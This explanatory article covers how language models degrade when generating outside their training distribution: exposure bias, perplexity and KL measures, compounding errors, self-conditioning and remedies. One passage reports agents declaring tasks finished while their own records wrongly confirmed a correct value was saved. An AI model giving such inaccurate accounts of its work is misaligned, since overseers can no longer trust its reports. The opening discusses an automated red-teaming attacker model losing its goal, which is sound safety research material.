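# How language models degrade when they generate text outside their training distribution

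## What it means to generate outside the training distribution

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes a language model trained on single prompts meant to make other models misbehave, and then run in conversations of up to 30 turns. After about 15 turns the model began to drop its assigned goal, and by turns 20 to 30 it was thanking its target for "thoughtful insights."

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. The contexts and continuations in that text, along with their frequencies, make up its training distribution. A context that is rare or absent in the training text is out of distribution, and a model often writes worse when it continues one. It may repeat itself, lose track of the task, change tone, or give a perfectly formed but wrong answer. Owiredu-Ashley calls the thank-you case attacker drift, and it affects safety testing, where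 one model probes another. The same kinds of failure also occur in long chats, in role-play and in software that makes a model fill in a form.

### One token at a time

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The chain rule of probability turns these single-step predictions into a probability for a whole text x:

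p(x) = ∏ p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, and x_<t is all the tokens before it. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. Drawing the token is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls it. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, while higher values make it choose unlikely tokens more often. The context is the tokens the model conditions on at a given step, and the context window is its maximum length. The context window was 2,048 tokens for Pythia, a family of open research models, and 131,072 for Owiredu-Ashley's attacker.

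In pretraining, developers adjust a model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next in a huge corpus. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) explains that a model able to represent any function would do this best by reproducing the corpus's next-token frequencies. If a phrase occurs 40 times, 30 of them before the word "the," the ideal probability for "the" is 30/40, or 0.75. For a phrase that never occurs, the same formula gives 0/0, so the training objective sets no target.

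A language model outputs a probability distribution over the next token for any input, even gibberish. Its last step, a function called softmax, converts one score per token into positive numbers that add up to 1. The model has no separate output to indicate that nothing like the input came up in training. For an unfamiliar input, the probabilities depend on how the model generalises from the contexts it did learn from, and the sampler still picks a token from them.

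Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any sort of document. To turn it into a chatbot, developers post-train it on conversations where special role tokens mark which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. The model learns to write the assistant's part. Post-training shifts the distribution substantially. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models on 343,951 real conversations to write the user's part instead. The resulting models matched human users better when training started from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant.

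### Why the context is what counts

A text generator supplies much of its own input, because each token it emits becomes part of the context for every later token. It can therefore start with text that resembles its training data and gradually produce a context that doesn't. An image classifier, by contrast, receives its inputs from elsewhere, and its answer to one photograph has no effect on the next. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about interactive uses, where the data depend on the model's own behaviour, and adds that the goals or the interaction protocol can shift as well as the words.

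Text can be new without being out of distribution. Izzo points out that strings of even 20 tokens rarely occur twice in a training corpus, so nearly every prompt is new in that sense, and models cope. For example, the fragment "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs exactly once in Pythia's corpus. A pure table of counts would assign all the probability to the one word that followed it. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model instead spread its probability about as widely as if it were choosing among 470 equally likely tokens, which seems right, since almost anything could come next. This smoothing lets a model handle new sentences of a familiar kind. It also shapes the model's predictions for unfamiliar kinds of text, where they may be poor. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar kinds is a matter of degree.

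### Four sources of mismatch

The most basic mismatch comes from the model's own errors. During pretraining, the model makes each prediction from a prefix supplied by the corpus. When it generates text, more and more of the prefix is its own output, including its mistakes. Researchers call this difference exposure bias. Its most recognisable symptom is repetition. Once a sentence has appeared twice, a third appearance becomes more likely, and each repetition further raises the chance of another. An arithmetic error can do similar damage less noticeably, because every later step builds on it.

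Models can fail on text of an unfamiliar length even when the context contains no errors. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to transform strings of four letters, writing out the intermediate steps. The rules work for strings of any length, but the models failed on strings of three or five letters. They added or removed letters to make their reasoning the length they had trained on.

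A large context window doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how much text a model can take in, and training may not have covered every length that fits. In Owiredu-Ashley's main experiment, each attacker message was capped at 512 tokens, so 30 of them would total at most about 15,000 tokens. The target's replies would have had to average nearly 3,900 tokens each to fill the rest of the window. If the early runs used similar settings, the attacker probably lost its goal well before the window was full.

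A conversation's structure, and the model's role in it, can also fall outside the training distribution. Naous and colleagues asked assistant models to play a human user. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the other side said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer, which a real user wouldn't know either. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, stayed in the user's role only 39 percent of the time and otherwise answered the question. Each sentence of such output looks fine, but the tone or the goal is wrong.

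Forced tokens differ from the earlier cases because an outside program creates the mismatch. In constrained decoding, software blocks any token that would break a required format. Suppose a form accepts only "yes" or "no," and the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to "It" (the start of "It depends"), 0.02 to "yes" and 0.01 to "no." The software discards the 0.97 and rescales the remaining 0.03, known as the feasible mass, so "yes" comes out two times in three. The output is always valid, but it doesn't show that the model gave the two allowed answers a combined probability of only 0.03. In a longer form, the forced token then becomes part of the context, and the model continues from a prefix it would almost never have written.

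In practice, these sources occur together. By turn 25 the attacker's context was long, had a structure its single-prompt training lacked, and included its own increasingly polite messages. We can't determine from the transcript which of these caused the degradation.

### Perplexity

To study drift, the gradual movement of output away from the assigned task, role or style, researchers need numbers. The commonest is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For N tokens it is

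PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t) )

If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. The model's average uncertainty is therefore the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. The minimum perplexity is 1, when the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1.

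Perplexity is good at showing that a model predicts a body of text poorly. Naous and colleagues measured the perplexity of two 8-billion-parameter models on messages that real users had sent to ChatGPT. It was 26.2 for an assistant version of Meta's Llama 3 and 5.6 for their own model, which they had trained to write like users. These scores still have to be interpreted carefully, because the base model scored 98.3, much worse than the assistant, but was the better starting point for learning to write like a user.

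Perplexity detects garbled text but misses many other kinds of drift. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) measured the perplexity of a handful of model-written continuations. A text made up of repetitions had one of the lowest scores, although repetition is a form of degeneration that a drift detector should flag. The highest score went to a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound. Perplexity also doesn't measure relevance. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about a dog asleep on a sofa, which can score well as a rendering of a sentence about the weather. A thank-you note in the middle of a courteous conversation is also fluent and easy to predict, so the attacker's worst messages may well have had some of its lowest perplexities.

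Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can also hide errors in long texts. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies models that copy strings of zeros and ones. It proves, for a broad class of transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current language models), that if a model copies some endless string with complete certainty, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly while its perplexity approaches 1, the lowest possible value. For example, if the correct copy is 999 zeros and then a one, a model that gives each zero a probability of 0.999 and the final one just 0.001 will almost surely get the last digit wrong. Its perplexity on the correct string is still about 1.008, against 1.001 for a thousand zeros copied perfectly. In a long conversation, the average can similarly hide the few tokens that determine whether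 the goal is kept, which is a reason to track perplexity turn by turn.

### KL divergence

A different approach compares two whole distributions at the same point in a text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution q from a reference p is

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

summed over all possible next tokens y. Say an attacker's next message can open with "Now" or "Thanks." A reference model that has kept the goal gives these 0.9 and 0.1, and the drifting model gives 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), about 0.51 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the two agreed. Swapping q and p gives 0.37, so the direction has to be stated.

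Unlike perplexity, this measure can detect that a model has lost its goal, if the reference model has kept it. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) computed it at every turn for three open models, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the reference. Divergence levelled off, and restating the goal lowered the level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller of two Llama models. These values are very large and stayed in a fairly narrow range from early turns to late ones, so most of each figure probably reflects the fact that Llama and GPT-4.1 are different models, and only the change from turn to turn is relevant to drift. Dongre and colleagues call the measure a proxy and supplement it with semantic similarity scores and a model acting as judge. Their controlled task ran for only eight turns, about half the number at which Owiredu-Ashley's attacker began to fail.

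### The circularity problem

Neither measure shows whether a context was in the training data, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of most models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers and found that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Laws in California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes how vague the early ones are. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories, such as public internet sources and licensed datasets, which aren't enough to work out how many 25-turn arguments were in a model's training data.

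People infer from a model's failure that the context was out of distribution. For example, when a model loses its goal at turn 25, an evaluator explains the failure by saying that the context was out of distribution, but the only evidence for this is that the model lost its goal. This kind of explanation fits every failure, so it rules nothing out.

How well a model predicts a text also doesn't reliably show whether its training data covered that text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models that reproduced sequences word for word after researchers had removed those sequences from the training data. Izzo found that Pythia still predicted badly in some contexts that occur more than 10,000 times in its corpus, mostly ones where many continuations are possible. One was a fragment of program code just before a variable name.

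Owiredu-Ashley assembled the attacker's fine-tuning data, and so knows more than most researchers about what the model was trained on. But the attacker began as Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant, whose own training data are not public, and a return to its earlier behavior as an assistant would look much like what happened. The paper's description of its data is also a little unclear, since it mentions single-turn examples in one place and lists a generator of multi-turn attack sequences in another. The proposed cause, that the target's cooperative language gradually outweighed the attacker's training, is plausible but remains a guess without a comparison attacker trained on long conversations.

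One way to avoid this circularity is to use models with open training corpora, where tools such as *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) can trace output back to training text. Another is to examine a model's internal activity before it generates anything. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on children's stories free of typos, so that typos were out of distribution by construction, then fed it misspelled stories. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and counted nearly 30 percent more active features when every word had a typo. The paper then applied the method to Llama 3.1, whose accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell from 66.7 to 51 percent with typos in 5 percent of words. Llama's training text surely contained plenty of misspellings, however,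 so calling them out of distribution for that model is again an inference.

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that control what a model sees in training. Zhao and colleagues trained models on three of the four ways to combine two letter operations and tested them on the fourth. In one such test, the models got every intermediate step right but only 0.01 percent of the final answers. When the researchers added a little of the missing material, about 1.5 parts in 10,000, the models quickly learned the new combination. This recovery is much better evidence of a training gap than the original failure. It also shows why guessing what a closed model was trained on is risky, since a published summary of the data would never show such a small amount.

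## How a model's own errors feed later errors

Exposure bias comes from the way developers pretrain language models. If a model gives most of the probability to a wrong word, the training program still puts the right word into the prefix before the next prediction, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. This method, called teacher forcing, lets the program score every position in a document at once, and nearly all language models begin training with it. During generation, the wrong words stay in the prefix, and researchers disagree about how much harm this does.

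Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, point out that teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning, a method best known from robotics. In behaviour cloning, a learner such as a self-driving car is trained on recordings of an expert to predict what the expert did in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the corpus. Theorems about errors in behaviour cloning, such as a car drifting off the road, therefore also apply to text generation.

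### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

Suppose a learner imitates an expert for T steps. In situations that the expert would have reached, it makes a mistake with probability ε per step. If mistakes had no consequences, we would expect εT of them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a much worse bound:

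J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

Here J is the total cost over T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, π is the learner's way of acting and π* is the expert's. At each step, the learner has a chance of at most ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may put it in a situation that never came up in the recordings. A careful driver's recordings, for example, don't show how to get back from the edge of the road. Nothing limits the learner's error rate in such situations, so it could get all the remaining steps wrong. There are at most T of those, so the extra cost is at most T × ε × T.

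Some tasks really do get this bad. Ross and colleagues cite one where the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

The formula fits a chain of yes-or-no values in which each value depends on the one before. With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, a learner that always sees the correct previous value gets an average of 0.1 values wrong in 100 steps. If it has to use its own previous value, one mistake makes every later value wrong until a second mistake reverses it, and the average rises to 4.7.

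*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the loss function used for language models can give a better bound than εT². The older analysis counts wrong actions at single steps. Language models are trained to minimise the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token, and Foster and colleagues use this loss to bound the error over a whole sequence. They assume a learner that applies the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert exactly. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the error then grows only linearly with length. Human writers are more variable, since most sentences could continue in several ways, and for variable experts quadratic growth is unavoidable without further conditions. In simplified tests on text generation, performance was largely independent of length,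 although they describe these results as more nuanced than those for games and simulated robots. The εT² bound is best read as a worst case.

### The argument that long outputs must fail

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used a simpler calculation to argue that models which generate text token by token are doomed on long outputs. If each step is correct with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of getting T steps right is p^T. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to some level s:

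H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 has a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At p = 0.999, this horizon is 693 steps. When p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.693/(1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes it ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues are optimistic because of the same algebra. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent looks negligible on a test of single questions, but it lets a model that could manage an hour's work manage a day's, if steps take equal time.

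The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that a model never recovers from an error. If errors cluster in a few runs, more runs are flawless than the formula predicts from the average accuracy. If models recover, a long output can contain errors and still reach a correct result.

### Whether errors accumulate in ordinary text

Arora and colleagues tested the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for compounding errors. They gave it 20,000 openings of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles and had it continue each one to at most 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia stood in for the expert. At each step they measured how far the model's next-token distribution was from the expert's, and they compared the total with what it would have been on human-written prefixes.

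The total error grew almost quadratically with length. With greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), it exceeded the no-compounding level by about 61 percent, though a caption in the paper gives the excess as over 70 percent. With ordinary sampling, the excess was 39 percent. Both results are far below the worst case, since even the greedy total was only about 1.6 times the error expected without compounding, while the εT² bound for 512 tokens allows 512 times. The measurements also rely on a fine-tuned GPT-2 as a stand-in expert, and its probabilities may be no more reliable than the original model's when the context is highly repetitive. By one measure, nearly 90 percent of the four-token sequences in the greedy text were repeats.

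He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia, gave it prefixes of 20 to 100 tokens written either by people or by the model itself, and compared the next 20 tokens. Human prefixes improved the scores by only 1 or 2 percent, with no clear growth as the prefixes got longer. Serious exposure bias should have produced a clear advantage that grew with prefix length. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave the text an average quality score of 3.61 after human prefixes of 60 tokens and 3.59 after model prefixes.

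Tianxing He and colleagues also deliberately damaged the prefixes. Replacing 30 percent of the tokens with random ones lowered the scores by about 10 percent, but the drop shrank as the model kept writing. Even after a fully shuffled prefix, the model soon produced fairly good text. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias.

The disagreement is partly about length, since 100 tokens may be too few for slow growth to show. He and colleagues also sampled their text, and Arora and colleagues found the smaller excess with sampling. But the main difference is what counts as an error. He and colleagues mostly measured whether the output resembles Wikipedia, and an article that gets an officer's rank wrong in the first paragraph can still resemble Wikipedia for pages. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that picked words without regard to context would easily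 pass their test.

One reply to the p^T argument is that few tokens matter much for correctness. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, such as facts and logical connectives, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If each token in a 1,000-token text has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole text is correct is about 1 in 23,000. If only 90 key tokens carry that risk, the chance is about 40 percent. Arbuzov and colleagues take this proportion of key tokens, about 9 percent, from earlier measurements of how many tokens depend on distant context. But if the proportion is fixed, a text twice as long has twice as many key tokens, so accuracy still decays exponentially, only more slowly. To avoid exponential decay, the number of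 key tokens has to grow more slowly than the text. They offer this slower growth as a hypothesis, and they describe the whole model as a synthesis that they haven't fitted to data.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a different reason why small errors needn't build up. The numbers inside a transformer are always slightly off, but at the end of each step the program picks one token from the vocabulary. If it picks the right token, the next step starts from exactly the right text and the inaccuracy is gone. An inaccuracy affects later steps only if it is large enough to change which token is picked, in which case the wrong token stays in the context. The theory matched tests on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, all simple enough to have a definite answer.

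*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, May 2026) proposes replacing p^T, the probability that all T steps are correct, with a process that moves between two states, on track and off track. If the chance of leaving the track is 0.01 per step and the chance of returning is 0.1, the probability of being on track settles at 0.1/0.11, or about 91 percent, however long the output gets. Miranda expects recovery to come largely from a verifier, such as a proof checker that rejects an invalid step so that the model can try again. The post is a plan for an experiment and has no results yet.

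### The running-sum experiments

In prose, it's hard to agree on which tokens are errors. Sinha and colleagues therefore chose a task with one right answer at every turn. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user sends a word, and the model has to look up the word's number and reply with the running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the right replies are 88 and then 57. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

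The researchers tested two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, at sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn by the p^T formula. The models stayed near perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, so the difficulty came from maintaining the total while doing both.

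Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Carrying an old mistake forward didn't count as a new one, so it can't explain the decline. Two possible causes remained: the growing length of the context and the errors it contained.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies in the chat history with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, any remaining decline must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the error rate goes up, the errors are causing that further decline. This effect is self-conditioning, a rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors.

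Both effects appeared, but model size affected them differently. Larger models did better with a corrected history, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were near perfect at turn 100, but the same three still got steadily worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Just as correct examples show the model what kind of answer comes next, a long run of wrong totals makes another wrong total the most plausible continuation.

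Self-conditioning doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early, because a run counts as failed from its first mistake, and until then the model has no mistakes to condition on. After that first mistake, self-conditioning affects how many more errors follow and how likely the model is to recover. It matters most in tasks where a single error would otherwise be tolerable.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers instead of likely continuations, which may weaken a model's tendency to match its context. The chat software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and in the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier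 answers, which would keep old errors from affecting the new total.

Asking Gemma 3, an ordinary model, to reason step by step did not stop it from self-conditioning. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Gemma stopped reasoning if its earlier reasoning was missing from the history, so the researchers had to leave that text in and write faulty versions of it themselves.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks. They read annotated failures of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, to find runs where an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. By their estimate, this happened in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions; 33 percent on WebShop, a shopping simulation; and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They judged the runs by hand, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because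 it doesn't know what else to do.

### Later models and tests

No one seems to have published a rerun of the running-sum task on frontier models from 2026, but related experiments have tested newer models. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) put wrong answers into the earlier turns of conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on programming problems fell by an average of 36 percent after five turns with wrong answers. In the geometry experiments, wrong answers lowered accuracy by 37 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse even with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, so reasoning doesn't protect a model in every setting.

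Nam and colleagues asked the same question again after showing the model a wrong answer to it, so a model could fail just by copying. Seven smaller open models often copied. After ten turns with the same wrong multiple-choice answer, between 75 and 99 percent of their wrong choices were that answer. In the running sum, by contrast, each turn has a new right answer, so copying an old one would rarely help or even look plausible.

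*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) gives a general reason to be careful with planted errors. In its experiments, recording a failed move in the transcript pulled that move's probability towards a fixed level, regardless of its starting value. This raised the probability of moves the model would never have chosen and lowered the probability of mistakes it was already likely to make, though often not by enough to prevent a repeat. Nam and colleagues drew many of their wrong answers at random from the available options, so some of the copying they found may have come from planting unlikely errors. A model's own errors might do less damage.

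Thinking models recover from errors more often than ordinary instruction-following models in some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares the two after a detected failure in their reasoning. On problems that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered the right answer two to three times as often, but the ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test where pattern matching works well.

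The newest models still lose accuracy as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which one event must set off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (run in the programming tool Claude Code) scored about a fifth as high with 13 steps as with short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's tool, Codex CLI. The benchmark had no version with corrected intermediate steps, so the decline could come from the models' own errors or from the difficulty of connecting more parts.

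### Checking, shortening and correcting the history

Asking models to check their work did not reliably stop errors in the context from causing more errors. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their last total at every turn and to add up the whole list again if necessary. Gemma 3 improved at first, but checking used so many tokens that the model filled its context window sooner, and its performance then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. They often reasoned at excessive length and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

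Removing old turns from the context worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns, and it did better with shorter windows. The method suits a running total because the model needs only the last total and the new word. In a conversation whose instructions came in the first message, the same method would eventually delete those instructions.

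Starting over can also work better than repairing a failed attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small programming models on problems they had just failed. When a model was given its failed program, 33 to 68 percent of its next attempts were near copies of it. When the model was given only the original problem, 2 to 14 percent were near copies, and the model solved more problems. The advantage of starting over was smaller for larger models, whose failed programs were closer to being right.

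Another option is to leave the history alone and add the correct information. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger in which every line begins with a counter. Around step 100, Serval changed one of the model's past counter values so that it was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. This isn't strictly self-conditioning, because the model added 1 correctly each time and only the starting point was wrong. The reminders also came from a program with access to the true count, and most real tasks don't have such a program.

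An agent's error can persist in its saved work as well as in its history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up values and saving them. They froze 319 runs two-thirds of the way through, after the agent had saved a wrong value. Then they edited the history, had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over, and measured how many of the next few open squares ended up correct.

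Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for a meaningless note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value lowered it from 50 to 44 percent. The grid still contained the wrong value, but the history no longer gave the agent any reason to fix it. Sinha's corrected histories helped because there was nothing outside the conversation to correct. The agents in this experiment took over from other models, so the errors weren't strictly their own, but a similar mismatch between the record and the grid also arises without any editing. In 393 of 1,074 runs that an agent had declared finished, the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own record confirmed as saved.

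### Training on the model's own outputs

All these remedies change what is in the context. The alternative is to train the model on the kinds of context that it produces, so that they are no longer out of distribution. Ross and colleagues introduced the standard method for this, DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation." It works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first learner on the recordings.
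2. Let the learner act, and save every situation it gets into, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new learner on all the data so far and return to step 2. After enough rounds, keep the learner that performs best.

The recordings now show how to get back from the verge. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, some learner in the series satisfies

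J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

where ε is now the error rate of the best learner on the situations that the series of learners actually reached. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can put things right within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows linearly. With ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and u = 1, the bound allows about one mistake plus the constant, whereas εT² allows 1,000. But if a wrong action can't be undone, as when the car ends up in a river, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

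DAgger needs an expert throughout training. For a language model, this would mean asking people to supply the next word for millions of unfinished and often faulty texts. In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a cheaper substitute called scheduled sampling. During training, it sometimes replaces a word in the prefix with one the model generated, and it does so more often as training goes on. The model still has to predict the next word of the original text.

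Ferenc Huszár argued the same year that keeping the original text's next word as the target is a problem. Suppose half the texts in a corpus are "good morning" and half are "thank you." During training on a "thank you" text, the model generates "good" as its first word. The target for the second word is still "you," so training rewards the model for writing "good you." If all the first words come from the model, it will learn to follow "good" with "morning" and "you" equally often. More data doesn't help because the objective is inconsistent, meaning that a model that reproduced the corpus perfectly would not get the best score. DAgger avoids this by asking the expert for a new answer that fits the learner's situation.

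On-policy distillation uses a stronger language model as the expert. The model in training (the student) writes a text, and the stronger model (the teacher) computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that text. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the student's distribution and the teacher's. After a wrong step, the student therefore learns what the teacher would write next, which may be a correction. The teacher can do this for millions of tokens, which would be impractical for a person. The method helps only to the extent that the teacher predicts well after text containing errors, which may be outside the teacher's training distribution too.

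Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning for the 8-billion-parameter model. Distillation took about a tenth of the computing time and reached 74.4 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 67.6 percent for reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't include accuracy after planted errors. Still, Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 thinking models by distillation, so reinforcement learning may not be the only reason Qwen3 thinking models resist self-conditioning.

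The teacher can be the model itself. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) observes that a model often reasons well in a short context and badly in a long one. It proposes compressing the earlier reasoning into summaries, so that the model behaves in long tasks as it would with a short context. This method needs no stronger teacher, but it can't correct errors that the model also makes in short contexts.

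In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer, a program checks the result, and training makes successful answers more likely, so no teacher is needed to advise on each token. Since the model writes all of the text, some successful answers will contain an error followed by a correction, and training reinforces the correction along with the rest of the answer. Researchers proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias as early as 2015.

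It may also protect against errors in earlier turns, depending on what the training conversations contain. Nam and colleagues trained three small models with ordinary reinforcement learning, and again with wrong answers planted in the prompts. They then tested the models with three wrong answers in the conversation history. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model and type of test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With planted errors |
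|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, logical reasoning | 22.2 | 28.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, logical reasoning | 40.2 | 39.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, logical reasoning | 58.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, social reasoning | 45.8 | 47.3 | 65.2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning helped little except with Gemma. It trains a model on its own output, but only within a single answer, so the model never trains on conversations that already contain errors. Planting errors supplies those conversations, and the benefit often carried over to tests that weren't part of the training. It didn't carry over reliably to self-correction, where a model makes several attempts at a problem with only its own failed attempts as guidance. Nam and colleagues point out that self-correction requires a model to find the right answer as well as ignore the wrong one.

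## Contexts longer than those in training

Long contexts can make a model less accurate even when they contain no errors. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, smaller models became less accurate over 100 turns even when every earlier answer was correct. As a context grows, the numbers that encode position may take values that did not occur in training, and the model's attention spreads over more tokens. The model was also trained on less text of that length, because long documents are scarce.

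### How a model encodes position

A transformer uses attention to determine how much each earlier token affects the current one. It computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token so far. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The dot product alone ignores word order, so the model needs another way to represent position. According to *Jet-Long* (2026), most open-weight models use rotary position embedding (RoPE).

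RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. For a token at position m, it rotates pair j by the angle mθ_j, where

θ_j = b^(−2j/d)

Here b is a constant called the base, usually 10,000, d is the length of the vectors, and j runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. When the model multiplies a query at position m by a key at position n, only the difference between their rotations affects the result:

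a(m − n) = Σ_j [ A_j cos((m − n)θ_j) + B_j sin((m − n)θ_j) ]

The numbers A_j and B_j depend on what the two tokens are, and the rest depends only on the distance between them.

With d = 128 there are 64 pairs. The fastest rotates by one radian per token and completes a turn in about six tokens. The slowest rotates by 10,000^(−126/128), or about 0.000115 radians, per token and completes a turn in about 54,400 tokens. Over a training sequence of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair rotates only about 27 degrees, and its cosine falls from 1 to 0.89. At a distance of 32,768 tokens, the angle is 217 degrees and the cosine is −0.80, far outside that range. Of the 64 pairs, 18 never complete a turn within 4,096 tokens.

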